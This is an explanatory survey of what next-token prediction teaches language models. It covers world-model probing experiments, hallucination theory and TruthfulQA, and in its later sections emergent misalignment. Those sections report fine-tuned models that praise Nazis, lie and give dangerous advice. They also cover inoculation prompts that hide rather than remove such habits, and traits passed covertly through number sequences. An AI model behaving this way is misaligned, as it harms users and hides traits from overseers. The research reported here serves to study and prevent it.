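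Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a different lesson from Putnam's example, which is that reference depends on a word's history. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the pattern does not refer to anyone. But if a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a bad article and texts it to a friend, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead, but his word still refers to Peano because it comes from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

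A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's words may refer too. This does not strictly contradict Bender and Koller, because they ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words stand in that relation, even if the model has not learned it. Many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", so the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

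If they are right, relabelling does not prevent reference. A model trained on text by people who use "hot" for low temperatures would refer to low temperatures with "hot", even if all its probabilities matched those of an ordinary model with "hot" and "cold" exchanged. The two models would refer differently because different people wrote their training text, and the objective does not represent who wrote it. But referring in this way does not guarantee that a model is any more accurate about temperature than Luke is about Peano.

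Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and perhaps on whether it can have a minimal, implicit intention to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model cannot have such an intention. In one of their examples, Sita thinks a flying mammal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant. Borrowing a word from others also takes an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the historical view of reference, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

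The case for intentions is persuasive, at least for ambiguous words, but the case that language models lack them is less persuasive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of a model's initial vector for the word, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also argue that because models learn only to predict tokens, any beliefs or intentions they have must be about tokens. But what the training target scores doesn't by itself show what the trained system contains.

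*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the training text had already connected the words to the world. The paper agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen about where the connection comes from, but holds that it remains the writers' achievement and that a model can only weaken it, by making things up.

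Language-processing researchers are also divided. In a 2022 survey that the textbook cites, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. According to the textbook, Ellie Pavlick thinks the way to make progress is to study models' internal representations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intention suggests the same approach, since it holds that a speaker implicitly intends to communicate something when the speaker's thought of it explains their words. One could therefore look for separate internal states for the two kinds of bat, then change those states to test whether they control what the model writes.

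## What next-token predictors learn about the world behind the text

Researchers have found internal states and then changed them in networks that predict sequences much simpler than English. They generate the sequences from a source they understand, such as a board game, and check whether a network given only the sequences comes to represent that source. The next-token loss has no term for the board, but it can still reward a network for tracking it, because the board determines which moves can come next.

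### A source with a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a cycle of three digits, which are a 0, a 1, and a random digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor receives the digits but not the source's place in the cycle, which is the hidden state. In the long run half the digits are 0, so a predictor that uses only this frequency has a loss of 1 bit per digit. Using the previous digit as well lowers the loss to 0.918 bits, because the next digit differs from it two times in three. A predictor that also tracks the place in the cycle has a loss of 1 bit on the random digit and none on the other two, so its loss averages a third of a bit per digit.

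A predictor that starts partway through must infer the place in the cycle from the digits. Its belief state is the list of probabilities it should give to the hidden states after the digits so far. When a digit x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ in each state j:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the old belief in state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the predictor's probability for x. At the start, each place in the cycle has probability 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with weight 1/6. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become 2/3 and 1/3. So the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

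| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before any digits are seen, after "1, 0", and after "0, 1". But the belief states differ in these three cases, and so do the predictions for the digit after that. A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose information it needs one step later. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does.

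A transformer can access all the earlier tokens, so it could in principle recompute everything at each step without ever storing a belief state. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers do store one.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three tokens. An ideal predictor's belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the three hidden states, can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the possible points form a fractal. The researchers computed the correct belief state after every sequence and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64 final-layer activations that best matched these states. The projected activations reproduced the fractal.

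Regression can find patterns that are not there, so the researchers ran controls. A projection fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states with sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, and its accuracy improved as the loss fell.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents belief states or only next-token probabilities, because each determines the other. Shai and colleagues also tested a source that separates the two. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. An ideal predictor of this source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between belief states in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect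 fit, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. Not all the belief states could be distinguished in the final layer, where only the next token matters, but they could be in the combined activations of all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks.

So a network can learn distinctions that it does not need for its immediate prediction. But this evidence is correlational and does not show that the network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

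### A board game learned from lists of moves

An earlier experiment did test use. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict moves in 20 million random but legal games. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and was never given the board or the rules.

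The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That model's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some feature of the world from those activations, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the probe may have done much of the computation needed to extract it. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

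| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe does badly on the untrained network, so it can't be working out the board by itself. The linear probe did badly because Li and colleagues labelled discs as black or white, and the network did not use those labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works well if its labels depend on whose turn it is, so that a disc counts as "mine" or "theirs". The colour of a disc depends jointly on who owns it and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two, just as it cannot compute whether two coin tosses differ.

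To test whether the network used its board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 missing or extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could not occur in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorised the right moves for an impossible board, so it must compute legal moves from something that functions as a board.

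Any process with the same structure as Othello would have produced the same lists of moves, as Newman's objection implies, so we can't conclude that the network represents Othello in particular.

### What programs do

Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could get the meaning of code from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a learner that had not been given this ability. They used a simple version of Karel, a teaching language with five commands that move a robot around a grid and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of 500,000 training texts showed five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program that turned each starting grid into its result, but not the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million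 parameters to predict the next token of these texts. Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

Jin and Rinard then probed the model as it wrote for the robot's position after the commands so far, the direction it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Their strongest probe averaged 82.3 per cent across these features. During the second half of training, probe scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

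But the model might store only a list of its commands, and the probe might learn to work out the robot's state from them. A common check, Hewitt and Liang's control task, tests whether a probe can also learn random labels for words. Random labels would not work here because they would destroy the way each command builds on the one before. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turnRight" and "turnLeft" swapped meanings. In a more drastic version, every command changed meaning, and "turnRight" moved the robot forward. They trained new probes to predict the robot's state under the new meanings from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

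| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Strongest probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right exchanged | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| Drastically changed | 53.1% | 76.1% |

Every score fell with the changed meanings, so the original meanings are easier to extract from the activations. The drop was modest for the strongest probe, which can presumably do a good deal of translating itself. Jin and Rinard changed only the meanings the probes had to learn, not the activations, so this experiment does not show that the model uses the robot's state to choose a command.

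Jin and Rinard's result counts against the view that a text predictor can learn only surface patterns. But the model learned a relation between commands and grids, and the grids were also text. If Jin and Rinard had swapped the two turning commands throughout the corpus, the model would presumably have learned the swapped meanings.

### A taxi route without a map

A later study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), devised new tests and had less reassuring results. It trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". Some models were trained only on shortest paths, some on shortest paths computed with varied street lengths, and some on random walks. Nearly all of their top predictions were legal turns, and the model trained on shortest paths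 found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the position in a game. In one game similar to Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that always chooses a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Testing whether a model tracks the position therefore requires looking more than one move ahead.

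Vafa and colleagues devised two such tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model allows the continuations that tell them apart. They also forced the models to take detours. When they tried to draw a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced, it contained impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map.

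Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. In each of 200 tests, they edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, one move from the destination, and the model chose the correct turn from there 93 per cent of the time. When the edit used randomly chosen intersections instead, it did so 8 per cent of the time.

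The model's errors came from misidentifying the taxi's position on the map. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, and the signal for the current one weakens when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

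The models trained on shortest paths were different. Vafa and colleagues' scores for compression, distinction and detours run from 0 to 1. The detour column gives the share of routes that were valid when three in four turns were replaced with the model's least favoured legal turn. The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours | Intersections reliably readable |
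|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 99.6% |

Drawing a map from outputs was therefore misleading for the random-walk model, but Vafa and colleagues were right about the other two models and about the fragility of even the best one. The training data made the largest difference. Shortest paths rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without learning most of the map. Training on random walks encourages a model to learn the whole map, but the model trained this way also imitates their wandering and often overshoots its destination. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Li and colleagues' Othello models, where one trained on random games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly.

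### Orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict well by representing something other than what its designers intended. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they looked at how it learned something new. Newton's laws determine a planet's future from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that already used this state should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that depends on it, and should give similar answers for similar states.

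The transformer did not behave this way. Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

They then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. The formula was different in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample it was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law.

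Othello models also did poorly on this kind of test, even though their activations encode the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained such models to output the board, many of the boards were wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board. The models tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike. A probe shows whether information is present, and an intervention shows whether the model uses it for its usual task. This test measures whether the model builds on that information when learning a new task, which is a stricter requirement.

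In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing force law partly to how the orbits were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as numbers, added noise to the positions during training, and minimised squared error instead of next-token loss. They varied how many past positions the model could use, and probed it for gravitational force and for the size and shape of the elliptical orbit.

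| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Models that saw many past positions represented the orbit's ellipse, as Kepler did, while those that saw only two represented the force, as Newton did. The only evidence for this comes from linear probes, so the models may not use these quantities to predict. The models that saw more positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points. An ellipse is a good description of an orbit, but a designer who wanted the force law had to accept higher prediction error to get it.

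### Tests on general-purpose language models

The networks discussed so far learned only to predict sequences from a single domain. It is harder to isolate what prediction contributes to general-purpose language models, because many have had further training on instructions or human ratings.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the belief-state experiment on six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All three families include versions with further training, so the results do not isolate the effect of next-token prediction. Each model received 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from a source with hidden states, with no explanation. Of the 40 sources used, 30 were designed for the study and so were unlikely to appear in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000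 letters and then levelled off. At that stage, linear probes recovered the correct belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and source.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations with one from a different sequence. This moved the predictions towards those implied by the substituted belief state, whereas inserting random belief states did not. The models had therefore learned to track a new source from the prompt alone, with no change to their weights. However, for most sources, the main model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted no better than a simple method that is given the source's rules and uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether the information about letters beyond the next one affects what the model eventually writes.

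Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper includes a less favourable test, mostly on models that had received further training. Three people sit in three seats, and a series of statements narrows down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is weak evidence about current models. The test does show that language models, like models trained on taxi routes, can answer questions correctly without keeping a consistent record of the possibilities.

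### Equal losses, different abilities

If the loss alone determined what a model learns, two models with the same loss would be equally good at other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that they need not be, especially when the loss is close to its minimum. Three comparisons support this:

- after the loss has stopped falling, versions of a model from later in training still tend to do better on other tasks;
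- models trained with standard algorithms do better than models that were deliberately trained towards poor solutions with the same loss;
- larger models do better than smaller ones with the same loss.

The paper's explanation is that many parameter settings reach the same loss, and the training algorithm finds some of them more often than others. Some of a model's useful abilities therefore come from the algorithm and the architecture rather than the objective.

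The final step of a language model shows one reason why the loss leaves so much open. The model represents each token v by a vector E(v) and the context X by a vector Θ(X), and computes probabilities from their inner product:

p(v | X) ∝ exp(E(v) · Θ(X))

If we stretch one axis of all the token vectors tenfold and shrink the same axis of the context vectors tenfold, every inner product stays the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. But the distances between tokens change, so tokens that were close together may now be far apart. Wang (2026) points out in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that prediction generally identifies a class of equivalent representations rather than a single one. This is partly why separately trained models use different coordinates for the same passage.

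Wang also proves that if a model predicts accurately and its representations meet certain regularity conditions, common tokens that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors, and those that occur in different contexts do not. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between groups in the model had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, though the model was never shown the groups. This supports the distributional hypothesis, but words that occur in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" both occur before "water", "weather" and "drink", so a geometry based on context may place them close together even though a thermostat must distinguish hot from cold.

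### Which distinctions compression keeps

A model with limited capacity cannot keep every detail of its training data, and people don't keep every detail of what they hear. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) calls this the trade-off between compression and meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids". The short version saves effort and keeps what matters to a parent, but it wouldn't help someone looking for a lost Labrador. The paper compares how models and people make this trade-off by measuring how compactly they organise concepts, and it describes these measures as a proxy that does not capture every aspect of human concepts or reasoning. A compactness score can show how much detail a system discards, but not whether that detail mattered, because that depends on how the concept will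 be used.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes language model training as lossy compression, in which a model retains only the information relevant to its objective. The paper compares models with the information bottleneck bound, which is the most information a summary of a given size can contain about a chosen target, in this case the text that comes next. It reports that training on text brings models close to this bound, and that across families of openly available models, those closer to it tend to do better on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

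The link with benchmarks suggests that much of what helps to predict text also helps to answer questions. But under the bound, a detail is relevant only if it helps to predict the text, as the taxi models illustrate. A model trained on shortest paths can discard most of the map and still predict routes almost as well. A benchmark made of ordinary journeys would not reveal the loss, which would show only when a driver had to take a detour.

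## Where good prediction departs from what designers meant

A predictor that learned everything in its training data could still disappoint its designers, because cross-entropy also rewards it for reproducing errors in the data.

Suppose that 70 per cent of texts about smashing a mirror promise seven years of bad luck, and the other 30 per cent say that you just get broken glass. If a model gives the superstition a probability of q, its average loss on this point is

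L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The loss stops falling where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7.

| Probability given to the superstition | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.66 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.37 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.10 bits |

A model that samples its answers from the probabilities that best predict its training text repeats the superstition 70 per cent of the time. If its developers make it always give the most probable answer, it repeats the superstition every time, so it is wrong more often than the people who wrote that text.

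A better predictor also uses the context. Suppose that 80 of every 100 texts are forum posts and 20 come from reference works, and that 68 of the forum posts and 2 of the reference texts repeat the superstition. A model that can tell these sources apart gives the superstition a probability of 0.85 on a forum and 0.1 in a reference work, which lowers its average loss from 0.88 to 0.58 bits. It will then usually give the true answer to a prompt that reads like a reference work. Better prediction makes the truth easier to elicit, but the model still reproduces what each kind of source would contain.

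### Testing for popular errors

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested for this effect with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, the largest GPT-3 answered a question about a smashed mirror by predicting seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless answer.

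Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness does not help, which suggests that small models do not score well only because their answers are vague. Lin and colleagues had discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could exaggerate its failures, but another family of models that had played no part in the selection showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation is therefore the best explanation of the overall pattern, though not necessarily of every wrong answer.

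These results are dated because they mostly describe models trained only to predict text, and further training has since reduced common misconceptions. Researchers still use the questions, but often for other purposes, such as testing training methods that don't use human labels. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 of the questions to test whether models decline to answer when they have no supporting evidence. It counted every answer as a failure, so its scores do not show whether the models' answers repeated the misconceptions.

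### Falsehoods from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can learn to state falsehoods even from text that contains none. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, then use the model to classify a test set that is half corpus text and half randomly chosen errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of possible errors.

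They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its rate of misclassifying statements in this test, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The second is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the share of corpus text that passes the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

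The model gives any error that passes the threshold enough probability to generate it sometimes. If some corpus text fails the threshold, a calibrated model must generate about as much text that also fails. There are too few valid statements to make up that share at such low probabilities, so most of it consists of errors.

Birthdays are a good example, because nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. Kalai and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. The share seen once matters because it estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that the corpus never mentioned (an estimate that goes back to Alan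 Turing), not because the model forgets those particular birthdays.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the corpus badly. Cross-entropy favours calibration because, if a model gave too much or too little probability overall to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training.

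They blame grading for the errors that survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain.

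The argument about grading is less secure than the theorem. It shows that guessing is the best strategy under such tests, but it does not show that the tests caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both grading rules to compare them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer need not come from guessing, and that a grader may mark a correct answer wrong because it is missing from the reference list. A confidence threshold may also not help with popular errors. A predictor that gives the mirror superstition a probability of 0.7 would clear a threshold of 0.5, because its confidence reflects what people write.

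What counts as an error also differs between versions of the theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem lets the analyst decide which statements are valid, and it holds for any choice that makes every statement in the corpus valid. It cannot handle every case where a user means something unstated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, a mistake that neither the prompt nor the answer reveals.

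### Identical replies with different effects

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, usually applies the same loss only to the model's replies. For a reply r to a request c, the loss is −log p(r | c). It therefore doesn't specify how the model should respond to requests outside the dataset.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies,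 but the users now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the original tests. Because the second control had the same insecure replies as the original dataset, the requests must have made the difference.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training. It appeared with reinforcement learning too, where the model received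 only a score for each answer and had no wrong answers to copy.

The misbehaviour spreads even though a model that gave bad advice only about cars could fit the car data as well as a generally malicious one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find such a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule on a dataset of risky financial advice. Whenever one run was much better aligned than another, it also had a higher training loss. They cite Anna Soligo and colleagues, who had found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Since the loss allows both solutions, the reason seems to lie in the starting model.

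Wang and colleagues identified part of what the starting model contributes. They broke GPT-4o's activations into separate features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They argue that fine-tuning activates a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

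Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a complete change of persona. For each of 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's representation of the prompt and the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were merely instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. The same content also produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average when it appeared as code instead of as advice or conversation.

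The steering experiments are good evidence that a persona feature can control the behaviour in GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that a single feature explains every case. In one of their models, removing a direction associated with the misalignment caused by insecure code increased the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. Both accounts still attribute the spread of misalignment to representations that existed before fine-tuning.

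A replication, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. Reply length largely accounted for an early result in which a few aligned examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### Changing the instruction during training

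If the request affects what a model learns from a reply, developers can change the request to influence what the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that sentence for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

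The same method worked on insecure code. A model trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned elsewhere. Tan and colleagues compared several instructions to find out why. An instruction that described subtle errors in code also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not, nor did an irrelevant string of characters.

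They argue that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. For example, suppose a model chooses between two options and answers in Spanish with probability p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the Spanish option's score is then proportional to 1 − p.

| | Probability of Spanish | Surprisal | Size of the push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
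| Without the instruction | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |
| With the instruction | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0.05 |

With the instruction present, the loss on the language is already low, so the model's default language hardly changes. Training still pushes the model towards capitals, which the instruction does not predict. How surprising the training data is depends on the starting model. An instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after Tan and colleagues had taught the model that fact. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports an earlier finding that fits this explanation, which is that the more strongly an instruction elicits a habit, the better it inoculates against it.

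Inoculation often hides a habit without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues gave harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" to GPT-4.1 models inoculated on insecure code, some misalignment returned. They also trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the inoculated models never or almost never said their name was Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31 per cent of the time. The inoculated models nearly always said so when given the training instruction, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect. The original control, which gave a legitimate purpose for the insecure code, has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when test questions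 also mentioned a class, but GPT-4o models rarely did.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings the habit back more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicts the habit's return better than similarity of wording, but the evidence is correlational and covers two habits in one model family. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to make the trigger harder to reach by replacing the English description with a newly trained token that users cannot type. When users typed the English label after ordinary inoculation, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 8 per cent with the new token. The method failed on some other tasks, and in one model it also weakened a habit that the researchers wanted to keep.

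### Traits that pass through numbers

In inoculation, the unwanted trait is visible in the training text, but Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from text that doesn't visibly contain it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises their procedure. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it produce text on unrelated subjects, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining text, and asked it about its favourite animal. The student often inherited the teacher's preference.

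Cloud and colleagues mostly found it when teacher and student came from the same model, and a theorem of theirs helps to explain why. Suppose both start with the same parameters and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that says how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

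Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input is about. If the student started elsewhere, its J would be different and this guarantee would no longer hold. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single step of training from the shared starting point.

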